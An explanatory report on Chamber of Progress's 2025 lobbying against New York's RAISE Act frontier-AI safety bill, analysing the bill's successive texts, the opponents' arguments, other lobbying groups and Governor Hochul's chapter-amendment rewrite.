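# Chamber of Progress's campaign against New York's RAISE Act

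## What was the RAISE Act, and who is Chamber of Progress?

Chamber of Progress is an American technology trade group that describes itself as progressive. In 2025 it opposed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act. After the Legislature passed the bill, the group asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers rewrite much of it to follow a California law, and the rewritten version became law in March 2026.

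The RAISE Act applied to the companies that build the largest AI models, not the far greater number that only use them. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced it in the Assembly on March 5, 2025, and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in the Senate on March 27. According to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, Bores's memo accompanying the bill listed four things AI laboratories need to do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents.

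When the Senate passed the bill, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, compared its requirements to seatbelts and airbags. He said that many large AI companies had already promised to write safety plans, but no law required them to do so. He argued that a legal duty would remove the temptation to cut corners.

### What the bill required

The Legislature passed the second amended version of the RAISE Act, called the B print. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied one test to the model and another to the company. A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. A smaller model also counted if a developer spent more than $5 million on computing to make it from a frontier model by knowledge distillation,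 which uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one.

The bill also set a test for companies. Its duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such training. A start-up that distilled someone else's model for $6 million would have produced a frontier model without becoming a large developer. Universities were exempt when doing academic research. In *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), MultiState expected the law to reach OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and hardly anyone else.

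Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to write and implement a safety and security protocol. It had to describe the developer's protections against "critical harm", its defences against theft or misuse of the model, and its procedure for testing whether the model was too dangerous. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, send that copy to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and give both a fuller version on request. The developer also had to review the protocol every year and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

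The RAISE Act defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The model also had to have either helped someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acted with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable result of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

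Under the strictest clause, a large developer could not release a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The text did not make this depend on the developer's own judgment, although MultiState described the clause as a ban on models that the developer itself judged too dangerous. The bill also did not define "unreasonable", so a developer could have tested a model, found the risk acceptable and still faced a suit from an attorney general who disagreed. Most of the bill's other duties could be met with plans, records and reports, but the release ban could in principle have kept a product off the market.

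A developer also had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the homeland security division. The clock started when it learned of the incident or of facts that would reasonably lead it to believe one had happened. Apart from actual critical harm, four kinds of event qualified:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
- theft, leak or escape of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds
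- critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of the model

Such an event counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so developers would not have had to report a routine malfunction. Only the attorney general could enforce these duties, and private citizens gained no right to sue. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

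### What lawmakers removed before passage

The March version, which the New York State Senate lists as A6453, went further. It required every large developer to hire an independent auditor once a year. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material, assessed the company's compliance and internal controls, and signed a report listing any failures. The company would then have had to publish the report with redactions. A separate section barred developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing employees who warned the company or the attorney general of a substantial risk of critical harm. It protected contractors and unpaid advisers as well as staff, and set a fine of up to $10,000 per employee, payable to the person who suffered the retaliation.

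The B print contains neither section. Open States, a public database of legislation, dates the Senate's A print to June 3 and its B print to June 9, so lawmakers cut both sections in one of two rounds of amendment within a week. Bores's office explained that New York's Labor Law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the whistleblower section. MultiState reported that the audits had met objections over cost and effectiveness. It also noted that in the week after the bill passed, an expert group advising California on frontier models recommended third-party audits in its final report.

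The maximum fines also changed. The March text capped them at 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, or 15 percent for repeat violations. The B print capped them at $10 million and $30 million instead, which raised the maximum for companies that had spent less than $200 million and lowered it for those that had spent more. For a company that had spent $1 billion, the maximum fell from $50 million to $10 million for a first violation, and from $150 million to $30 million for later ones.

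Most of the smaller edits also narrowed the bill. They added a $5 million floor to the definition of a distilled frontier model. The March text applied to models acting with "limited" human intervention, while the B print says "no meaningful" intervention. The edits also removed a provision that held developers responsible for other people's misuse if the model had made the harm substantially easier or more likely, and another that required a company about to become a large developer to publish a safety protocol before training began. By the time the bill passed, two of the four demands in Bores's memo had disappeared, leaving a disclosure law with a release ban.

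### How a New York bill can change after it passes

Both houses passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025. New York's constitution sets no deadline for lawmakers to send a passed bill to the governor. Once the bill arrives, the governor has ten days to act on it, not counting Sundays, or thirty if the Legislature is out of session. When the Senate passes a bill first, as it did here, the sponsor can ask to have it held. By long-standing custom, lawmakers wait until the governor requests the bill, which can take until December if the bill is contentious. According to Open States, the RAISE Act reached Hochul on December 9, 180 days after it passed.

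Besides signing or vetoing the bill, the governor can then ask legislative leaders and the sponsor for changes. If they agree, she signs the bill as passed, and they promise to introduce a second bill, called a chapter amendment, containing the changes. These can range from fixing a drafting error to gutting the original bill. No law compels the Legislature to keep its promise, but MultiState observed that no legislature had risked breaking it. Hochul had used chapter amendments more than any of her predecessors, on roughly one in seven of the bills that reached her.

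Hochul signed the June text of the RAISE Act on December 19, ten days after it reached her. The Senate version of the amending bill, S8828, appeared on January 8, 2026. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* shows that it passed the Senate by 58 votes to 1 on January 28 and the Assembly on March 11. Hochul signed it on March 27, eight days after the June text was to take effect. That text had set its effective date as the ninetieth day after it became law, which was March 19.

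This procedure makes the governor's office the obvious place for an organization to lobby against a bill. In June, the organization would have had to win over a majority in one of two chambers. From then until December, it had to persuade only the governor and her staff. It did not need to win another floor vote, and the governor could reopen any line of the text. The sponsors had to bargain knowing they could lose the whole bill. In 2023, lawmakers passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June, and Governor Hochul called for the bill on December 22 and vetoed it. With the RAISE Act, MultiState reported, she threatened either to replace the whole text with California's law or to veto it outright.

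Asking for a veto can help a bill's opponents even when the governor refuses, because it gives her more leverage to ask for changes. In June 2025, MultiState predicted that lobbying on the scale of the fight over SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would move to Albany.

### Chamber of Progress

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google lobbyist, founded Chamber of Progress in November 2020 and announced it the following March. He had also worked for the scooter company Lime and as press secretary to Senator Joe Lieberman. In Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021), he described the group as a way to repair relations between technology companies and their critics, and compared the task to marriage counseling. He said it would work on income inequality, the social safety net and climate change as well as the industry's usual concerns, such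 as competition policy and Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Its early board members included Julie Samuels, who ran Tech:NYC, the association of New York's technology companies.

Chamber of Progress is legally a business league, the American tax category for trade associations, and is based in McLean, Virginia. It does not disclose how much each company gives. Tech Oversight's *Amazons DC Influence Operation* (2023) lists Amazon, Facebook and Google among the group's founders. For 2025, the year of the RAISE Act campaign, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Seeks to Bolster Democratic Ties Ahead of 2026 Election* (2025) names Apple and Google among its funders, and Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* includes it among the groups that receive the most substantial contributions from the company's American policy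 team.

Google is thus the clearest case of a company that was funding the group in 2025 and was likely to be covered by the bill. Meta, Facebook's parent, also builds frontier models and backed the group at its founding. Apple and Amazon train their own models, but MultiState named neither among the developers it expected the law to cover. Many of the group's other backers over the years, such as Uber, DoorDash, Instacart and StubHub, sell rides, deliveries or tickets and had little direct stake in rules for frontier models.

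Google also funded many of the group's allies. Chamber of Progress was the first of nine signatories to a May 12, 2025 letter opposing the bill, which appears in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. Seven of the other eight were organizations, and Google lists all of them except the Business Software Alliance as recipients. Being on that list proves little about any one group's independence, since it also includes the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Knowledge and the Center for American Progress.

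Chamber of Progress calls itself a "center-left tech industry policy coalition" in its National Law Review profile and says its corporate partners have neither a vote on its positions nor a veto over them. Critics call it a corporate front. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large platforms, counts it among outside groups that advance Amazon's interests while appearing independent.

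The two accounts are partly compatible, since a funder doesn't need a formal vote if the group already agrees with it on the issues that matter. The group's record partly supports each account. It has supported voting-rights legislation and a higher corporate tax, which its own partners would have to pay. It also opposed the 2021 antitrust bills, resisted California's efforts to classify ride-share drivers as employees, and welcomed the defeat of a union drive at an Amazon warehouse in Alabama. It has generally sided with the industry on proposals that would have regulated its partners' core business.

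Chamber of Progress's closeness to Democrats mattered in Albany, where a Democratic governor was to decide on a bill by two Democratic sponsors. In September 2025, when the RAISE Act had not yet been delivered to the governor, the group launched an initiative to mend relations between the party and Silicon Valley before the 2026 midterm elections. After those elections, it urged the incoming Congress to write AI safety rules, so it does not reject such rules altogether (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

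## What did Chamber of Progress argue, and did its arguments fit the bill?

Chamber of Progress made its case in three texts. Only the joint letter, which it and eight other signatories sent to the leaders of both parties in both houses on May 12, 2025, sets out the arguments at length. R Street's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces it in full. By the end of June, Chamber of Progress had also issued a statement on the bill, and by early October it had written to Hochul asking for a veto. The wording of these two later texts comes from press reports. National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025) quoted the statement as calling passage "an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* quoted the veto letter's claim that the bill "lacks a clear policy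 rationale".

### Which version the letter addressed

The signatories objected to annual audits and cited the subdivision that required them, § 1421(4). That number fits the March text, since subdivision 4 of the B print deals with incident reports. The dates fit too. Open States' *A 6453* (2025) shows that the Assembly's first amended version, the A print, appeared on May 16, four days after the letter. The Senate's followed on June 3. Several of the provisions at issue changed between March and the vote on June 12:

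| Provision | March text | Senate A print, June 3 | B print, June 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual outside audit | Required | Required | Removed |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of training compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million |
| Fine for retaliating against staff | Up to $10,000 per employee | Up to $10,000 per employee | Removed |
| Contract terms shifting liability to customers | Void | Void | Clause removed |
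| Limit to models with a New York connection | None | Added | Kept |

The letter's complaints about audits, compute-based fines and the lack of any required link to New York were accurate in May but out of date by the time the bill passed. The audit requirement stayed in longest. It was still in the New York State Senate's first amended version (the A print) and was removed only three days before passage.

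The signatories also misread one of the fines. They wrote that the bill tied penalties to "personnel headcount" as well as to computing costs, and so punished companies for the resources that drive research. The New York State Senate's March text contained a fine of up to $10,000 "per employee", but only for retaliation, so a company with 5,000 staff that punished one whistleblower would have owed at most $10,000.

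The complaint about computing costs was correct, but the flat caps that replaced the formula raised the maximum penalty for any company that had spent less than $200 million on computing. Those included the smallest companies covered by the bill, which were the closest to the "upstart" developers the letter defended.

### Barriers before release

The signatories objected mainly that the bill regulated models before anyone had used them. They argued that AI developers make progress by testing and refining quickly, and that compliance work before each release would slow them down. They added that the bill might require "affirmative approval" before a company could introduce a model or significantly update it.

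No version of the bill required state approval before a release. A developer had to send the state its safety protocol, but no official had to read it or reply before the release. The audits were yearly and not tied to product launches. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading published on the forum LessWrong, called the bill "centrally a transparency bill" and estimated that an incident report would take about two sentences.

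The bill did contain one true barrier, which the joint letter never mentioned. The bill banned releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have supported the signatories' case better than the audits did, because the attorney general could have asked a court to block a release. The worry about updates also had some basis, because the bill set duties "before deploying a frontier model" without stating when an updated model became a new one. A company that changed its model every few weeks could not have told from the text how often to repeat its tests.

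How strict the ban was depended on the word "unreasonable", which the bill left undefined, along with "reasonable" protections and "appropriate" safeguards. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Bores wrote that companies could not release models that their own tests found too risky. The ban itself was broader, because it did not depend on the company's tests. Encode, an advocacy group that campaigned for the bill, answered the charge of vagueness by pointing out that "unreasonable risk" is a familiar legal standard and that detailed technical rules would soon be out of date.

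Critics replied that a familiar phrase could still leave the attorney general a lot of discretion. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected to this discretion over what counted as an unreasonable risk. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read "reasonable", as it does under many laws.

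A judge would have made the final decision, because the attorney general could impose nothing without going to court. But judges usually decide what is reasonable by looking at accepted practice and earlier cases, and in 2025 frontier AI had little of either. Encode was right that courts know how to apply such words, but that would not have helped a developer know in advance whether it could safely release a particular model.

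### Startups and the "eviction notice"

Citing the trade association Tech:NYC, the signatories said New York had more than 2,000 AI startups, including 35 private companies worth at least $1 billion. They said these companies had raised over $17 billion and that the bill put innovators like them at risk.

Almost none of the 2,000 companies in the letter could have come under the bill, which covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Gounardes stressed this limit in The Decoder's *New York may soon require AI giants to publish safety protocols*, and the letter's own figures support him. Spread across 2,000 companies, the $17 billion raised comes to $8.5 million each for all purposes, less than a tenth of the threshold. If the letter meant that the 35 unicorns alone had raised the money, they averaged about $486 million each and a few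 might have passed the threshold, but they are less than 2 percent of the companies. Even if every dollar had gone into training, $17 billion would have brought only about 170 companies to $100 million.

The New York State Senate's June version of the bill, the B print, made the threshold harder to reach. It counted only the cost of computing for the final training run, while the March text counted all the computing used to train a model, including experiments and failed attempts.

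Chamber of Progress had two better answers than the figure of 2,000. One is that startups grow, and a young company with no revenue can still spend heavily on training. Transformer gave Safe Superintelligence, led by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, as a likely example. *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also saw a risk to "smaller companies". Gounardes replied that this "misses the mark".

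Falling computer prices would not by themselves have brought small companies under the bill, because a model had to cost more than $100 million in computing as well as use more than 10^26 operations. A company that crossed both thresholds would already have spent $100 million on computing, and writing a safety protocol would have cost little by comparison. The March text also placed duties on companies that were about to cross the thresholds, but lawmakers dropped those duties before the vote.

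The bill could also have affected startups because they build their products on other companies' models. The signatories warned of "a slowdown of the entire AI stack", meaning that rules for the largest developers would also affect everyone who relied on those developers. The AI Alliance, an association whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, predicted that developers would probably not offer their advanced models in New York at all, according to Andrews in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. A startup far below the threshold could then have lost the model its product ran on.

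The "eviction notice" makes sense only if large developers would have withheld their models from New York, giving startups a reason to leave. Small startups had no duties under the bill to escape by moving to New Jersey, and large developers could not have escaped theirs by moving their offices, since the bill applied to any model operating in New York.

The bill's supporters thought that unlikely. Encode noted that opponents had predicted an exodus over earlier New York laws, including those on children's social media use and the right to repair electronics, and that it had not happened. Bores pointed to the state's 2017 cybersecurity rules for financial companies and its 2019 data security law. Wall Street, he wrote, "did not relocate to Delaware." These cases show that companies seldom give up a market as large as New York. However, Bores's two examples set security and reporting duties,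 and he mentioned nothing in them like the bill's release ban.

More direct evidence came in August 2025, when Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others agreed to follow the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, said this disproved the claim that such safeguards were impossible to follow. Companies that signed the European code might still have objected to parts of New York's bill, but their signing makes it harder to believe that they would have left the state over having to publish a safety plan.

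### Misuse by other people

The signatories said the bill made developers responsible for what other people did with their models, even through applications someone else had built. They compared this to holding a car manufacturer responsible for every accident on the road. National Law Review listed this objection among the most common criticisms of the bill.

The bill fined developers for failing in their own duties, such as writing a protocol or putting safeguards in place, and did not make them compensate victims. But the signatories were right that a developer would have had to anticipate what other people might do with its model. Both the March text and the B print required a developer to test whether its model could be misused, modified or combined with other software in dangerous ways.

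Chamber of Progress was wrong that a developer would have had to foresee "every possible misuse". Encode replied that the bill concerned only a narrow set of extreme risks, and that safety assessments for cars, drugs and aircraft never identify every danger either. But Encode understated the bill by writing that developers only had to report on how they were testing for these risks. They also had to put safeguards in place and hold back a model that was too dangerous. Encode also described the harms as occurring "in a single incident", a limit that appears in neither the March nor the June text of the bill.

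The complaint had more force against the March version, which cancelled any contract term that shifted liability under the act to customers and required courts to look past corporate structures set up to avoid liability. Both clauses were still in the Senate's A print of June 3. The B print, six days later, dropped them and added a clause letting developers argue that someone else was to blame.

The test for harm caused by other people also changed. Suppose a terrorist used a model to help make a nerve agent. Under the March text, the harm counted as the developer's if the model had made the attack substantially easier. The June text also required the attack to be a foreseeable result of the developer's activities that better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced. American courts treat car makers similarly, in that they can be liable for foreseeable crash injuries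 that a safer design would have prevented.

Instead of the bill, the signatories proposed rules aimed at "specific misuse of AI", along with industry best practices, safety research and enforcement of existing law. They did not name a misuse that needed a new rule or a law that needed better enforcement. Encode answered that the state could regulate both developers and users, as it does with cars and chemicals, and that it might be too late to prosecute someone after they had made a bioweapon.

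Punishing misuse works best when there is an offender to find and the damage is limited, as with most fraud. The bill dealt with mass casualties and billion-dollar losses, where prosecuting someone afterwards repairs very little. It also covered harm caused by a model acting with no meaningful human intervention, where there might be no one to prosecute for misuse.

### Whether there was a case for acting

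The joint letter called the bill premature. It argued that a sweeping new regulation needs a clear goal, a policy rationale and evidence that its benefits outweigh its costs, and that the RAISE Act fell short on all three. The veto letter made nearly the same argument to Hochul months later, saying the bill lacked a rationale, a concrete benefit to the public and any "demonstrated urgency".

The bill did have a goal, to prevent critical harm, and its sponsors gave a clear rationale, though Hochul could have found it unconvincing. Bores described a race in which one company spends six months testing a model while its rival spends three and launches first. The more careful company loses customers and cuts its testing the next time. Bores told Andrews that AI companies had not lived up to the voluntary safety commitments they made during the Biden administration and at a 2024 summit in Seoul.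 He said the bill held them "to even less than what they promised".

Supporters quoted the industry itself to argue that the matter was urgent. Encode cited a February 2025 safety review in which OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In July, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, cited a similar warning from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Such warnings from a leading developer made it difficult to call the danger undemonstrated, though a trade group could still argue that Congress should act first.

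Chamber of Progress made a stronger point when it asked about the bill's benefits. Evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon does not show that a published safety plan would stop them. Bores's main evidence that such rules work was that New York's attorney general had won cases and settlements under the state's cybersecurity laws. That shows the state enforced the laws, but not how many breaches they prevented.

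His point about voluntary commitments also supported both sides. If companies had already promised most of what the bill required, complying would cost them little, but the bill would change little unless they were likely to break their promises, as Bores believed they were. The signatories asked for a comparison of costs and benefits but did not estimate the costs.

### Empire AI and reach beyond New York

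The signatories said the bill exempted Empire AI, a state-backed research project involving New York's universities. They asked why any large models should be exempt if large models were dangerous, and argued that the exemption amounted to an admission that the whole effort was unnecessary.

No version of the bill mentioned Empire AI. The exemption covered accredited colleges and universities, and only "to the extent" that they were doing academic research. A university that sold a frontier model commercially would have lost it. Much of Empire AI's work would probably have qualified, but a model trained by the consortium itself, rather than by a member university, would have been less certain to. Bores told Andrews that he saw the bill as consistent with the project.

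It was fair to question the university exemption, because a dangerous model is no safer when it comes from a university. But a questionable exemption is a reason to narrow it, and doesn't show that commercial models need no rules.

The objection to the bill's geographic reach was stronger. The March text applied to large developers anywhere, whether or not they did business in New York, and the signatories said this would make the state a "de facto national regulator". The later versions covered only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". That resolved the complaint about companies with no connection to the state, but changed little in practice for the largest developers, whose models are available almost everywhere. A company cannot easily train a separate model for New York, so a safety protocol written to comply with the bill would have covered the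 same model across the country.

### What the group had said in California

Chamber of Progress had made many of the same arguments against California's SB 1047. In a March 11, 2024, letter to the chair of the state Senate Judiciary Committee, Chamber of Progress (2024) said lawmakers should address "problematic users" instead of model developers. It objected to making developers guard against misuse by third parties, predicted that the bill would harm startups, and noted that California was home to 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies.

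Some of these arguments fitted California's SB 1047 better than the RAISE Act. The group said SB 1047 required a developer to make a safety determination before training began, and counted dangerous abilities that appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. The RAISE Act required no such determination. Encode said the New York sponsors had learned from the complaints about SB 1047, and that their bill created no new regulator and no liability for misuse of models that others had derived from a developer's original.

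The startup argument also fit New York's bill less well than California's. Chamber of Progress had complained that California's SB 1047 favored the largest existing models, and models built on them, over new competitors. The RAISE Act's duties applied only to the biggest spenders, yet the joint letter still called it a barrier to entry.

Chamber of Progress's objections to the RAISE Act's audits, compute-based fines and reach beyond New York were new in 2025, as was its use of a public computing project as evidence against the bill. In California, the group had praised SB 1047's plan to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but opposed the rest of that bill.

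The tone changed too. In 2024 the group accused California's lawmakers of forcing developers into "speculative fiction" about nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality". The New York signatories still wrote of "theoretical harms", but they began by saying they shared the goal of safe AI, and they focused more on whether the bill would achieve it.

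## Who else pressed Hochul, and what was Chamber of Progress's part?

Chamber of Progress was one of at least a dozen organizations that opposed the RAISE Act. Some only wrote letters, while others also hired lobbyists, bought advertising or raised money for Hochul's re-election. Chamber of Progress is known only to have written letters and issued a statement, and the known spending came from others.

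### The other signatories of the joint letter

Like Chamber of Progress, four of the eight other signatories were trade associations for technology companies: the Software & Information Industry Association, the Business Software Alliance, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and NetChoice. Engine is a nonprofit that represents startups in policy debates. The R Street Institute and TechFreedom are think tanks that favor free markets and light regulation. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, signed as an individual.

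NetChoice, R Street and TechFreedom argue from free-market principles, which carry less weight with Democrats than with Republicans. Chamber of Progress, which calls itself center-left, was therefore a useful first signatory on a letter to the Democratic-controlled Legislature.

### Separate appeals to Hochul

Three of the trade associations also wrote or appealed to Hochul on their own. NetChoice and CCIA did so on June 17, five days after the bill passed, and the Software & Information Industry Association followed in July.

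NetChoice added a constitutional argument. *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025) argued that making a company describe how it would "reduce the risk of critical harm" compels it to speak, which raises a First Amendment problem. Hedger relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 case in which a federal appeals court accepted a similar objection to a California law on children's online safety. That law made businesses give opinions about the harm their websites might do.

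The ruling did not bind courts in New York, which is under a different federal appeals court. A judge might also have treated a company's description of its tests differently from its opinion of its own product. NetChoice's argument went further than Chamber of Progress's complaints because it attacked disclosure itself. Hochul modeled her rewrite on California's SB 53, which also makes developers publish their safety plans, so copying that law could not have satisfied NetChoice.

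CCIA focused on open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. In a June 3 letter to Assembly leaders, CCIA (2025) explained that developers of these models rely on licenses in which the user accepts liability. It traced the practice back at least to the GNU General Public License, a widely used free software license. The bill still voided such terms at that point. CCIA's concern was reasonable, because a developer that gives its model away has no other contract with its users.

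Two weeks later CCIA (2025) urged Hochul to veto the bill, repeating as one of its reasons that the bill would ban these safeguards. Lawmakers had already removed the clause on which that claim was based.

### Opponents outside the coalition

Tech:NYC did not sign the joint letter, although the letter used its figures. Its president, Julie Samuels, had sat on Chamber of Progress's early board. In a statement on June 18, Tech:NYC (2025) warned that the RAISE Act and several other newly passed bills would burden startups and keep finance, advertising and medicine from adopting AI. The RAISE Act put no duties on a bank or hospital that only used a model, so the warning about adoption did not fit it well. The statement did not call for a veto. By December, a Tech:NYC representative had told The New York Times that the association wanted the bill to look more like California's law, Dayen reported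 in The American Prospect.

About 30 venture investors, ten of them from Union Square Ventures, wrote to the Assembly speaker and the Senate majority leader on May 29, in a letter that appears in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). The investors argued that few qualified AI auditors existed, so mandatory audits would delay products and give an unproven industry power over what developers could build. They asked lawmakers to reconsider the audit and liability rules. Eleven days later, the B print dropped the audits and narrowed the liability provisions. The joint letter had also criticized the audits, and it is unclear which letter, if either, influenced the sponsors.

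On June 10, the AI Alliance, which had predicted that developers would withhold their models from New York, also wrote to the two legislative leaders. AI Alliance (2025) argued that the number of computing operations used in training is a poor measure of danger, because training keeps getting more efficient and smaller models already compete with the largest. That is a fair criticism of the 10^26 threshold. But if smaller models can be just as dangerous, lawmakers could just as well cover more models as drop the bill.

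The AI Alliance's members include New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth and Carnegie Mellon as well as technology companies. For the Verge article *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, Field (2025) asked the universities whether they knew that the Alliance was advertising against the bill. Only Northeastern University replied, and it gave no comment before publication. The universities' membership alone doesn't show that any of them opposed the bill.

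The Consumer Technology Association, another trade group, with more than 1,200 member companies, also objected three days before the vote, in its *Memorandum in Opposition S.6953A (Gounardes)/A.6453A (Bores)* (2025).

The American Innovators Network, which is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, ran a campaign page called *Protect New York's Tech Economy* that urged New Yorkers to tell Hochul to veto the bill. It warned that the $100 million threshold covered a company's whole lifetime and all the research behind its models, so that "every startup will eventually be covered." A developer's spending on frontier models did add up over time, but the June text left out research costs. A startup that never trained a frontier model would not have come under the bill, however long it stayed in business.

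### Lobbying and advertising money

The most complete figures are for the American Innovators Network. Transformer found in state disclosure records that the network signed contracts in 2025 worth more than $250,000 with firms to lobby in Albany and across the state. One contract, with J Strategies, covered "hyperlocal activation services", including online petitions, social media campaigns and recruiting people to "champion responsible AI".

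From the start of June, the network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. It spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act, and these ads appeared more than six million times. Its Facebook ads cost between $57,000 and almost $70,000 and appeared about two million times, and some gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor. The contract and advertising figures may overlap, since the J Strategies contract included social media work, and Transformer gave the network's total only as $300,000 or more.

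The AI Alliance spent much less. Field estimated from Meta's public ad library that the group paid between $17,000 and $25,000 for ads that began on November 23 and may have reached more than two million people. In the ads, titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth", the group said the bill would slow an industry that supported 400,000 high-tech jobs.

Large companies also lobbied directly. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act. Dollar figures for either company's work on this bill are hard to find. New York also does not make lobbyists disclose whether they support or oppose a bill, according to *Memo of Support S9557 (Mayer) / A9559 (Rajkumar)* (2026) from Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for open government. Bloomberg Government's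 *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reported that Anthropic registered to lobby in Albany for the first time in July 2025, but state filings cannot show what it wanted there.

Both sides raised money for Hochul's re-election while she was considering the bill. On October 3 Bores co-hosted a fundraiser at a Manhattan restaurant that brought in nearly $250,000, according to San Francisco Public Press, which cited The New York Times. Hochul later raised money in San Francisco with help from Samuels and Ron Conway, an investor who had signed the May 29 letter. Dayen's unnamed sources suggested that she had let the bill wait to collect from both camps. Her office denied any connection. In Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, it said that donations "have no impact on government decisions".

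Leading the Future, a political committee whose donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began advertising against Bores's run for Congress in December 2025 and spent about $8 million opposing him, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. A committee linked to Anthropic spent around $11 million supporting him, but Bores lost the June 2026 Democratic primary by roughly four points to Micah Lasher, whom Hochul had endorsed (City & State, 2026).

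### The campaign for the bill

San Francisco Public Press reported that 73 of the 79 letters submitted to legislators backed the bill. That count is a poor measure of influence, because a letter from nine signatories counts the same as a letter from one person. Transformer listed labor groups, startups, investors and AI experts among the supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks.

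More than 150 New York parents wrote to Hochul on December 12, three days after she proposed her rewrite, and asked her to sign the bill as the Legislature had passed it. Some of them had lost children and blamed chatbots and social media. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) organized the letter with ParentsTogether, and had also signed a coalition letter supporting the bill in November.

The parents overstated what the bill would do for children. In their letter, which The Tech Oversight Project (2025) published, they said it would stop a company from releasing a model that "encourages self-harm in minors". The release ban applied only to critical harm, and a chatbot that talked a teenager into self-harm would almost never have qualified. The American Innovators Network was more accurate when it told the public that the law would do little for children's safety.

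The parents' other main request, that companies publish and follow their safety plans, did match the bill. They also pointed out that without the bill, a developer could keep an extreme safety problem secret, which the 72-hour reporting rule would have prevented.

Supporters often cited a poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers backed the bill and 8 percent opposed it. The polling firm Beacon Research interviewed 1,002 registered voters online between May 15 and May 20, 2025. Three days before the Legislature voted, Shelter (2025) announced the results in *NEW POLL*, an article that Empire Report marked as sponsored content. Shelter, who heads the firm and has long worked for the campaign committee of the Assembly's Democrats, did not name a client or print the question.

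The missing question matters because most respondents had probably never heard of the bill and were judging it by the interviewer's description. Shelter described it as a way to keep New Yorkers safe from catastrophes such as disruptions to the power grid. If the question used similar words and mentioned no drawbacks, it would have drawn high support for almost any bill. The interviews took place before lawmakers removed the audits and the whistleblower section. The poll is fair evidence that voters of both parties liked the idea of safety testing, with 87 percent of Democrats and 82 percent of Republicans in favor. It shows little about whether they preferred the June text to California's.

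### Chamber of Progress's own part

Chamber of Progress probably organized the joint letter. It signed first, and CCIA filed the document on its website as the "chamber-of-progress-coalition-letter". Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) reported on the letter the same day and named Chamber of Progress first among the signatories. The group then issued its statement and asked Hochul to veto the bill, as NetChoice and CCIA did.

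A web search found no New York lobbying filing by Chamber of Progress. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the state publishes lobbying registrations in a dataset that an ordinary search may miss. In that dataset, the State of New York's *Lobbyist Statement of Registration*, lobbyists list the subjects they expect to work on, the officials they expect to approach and the money involved.

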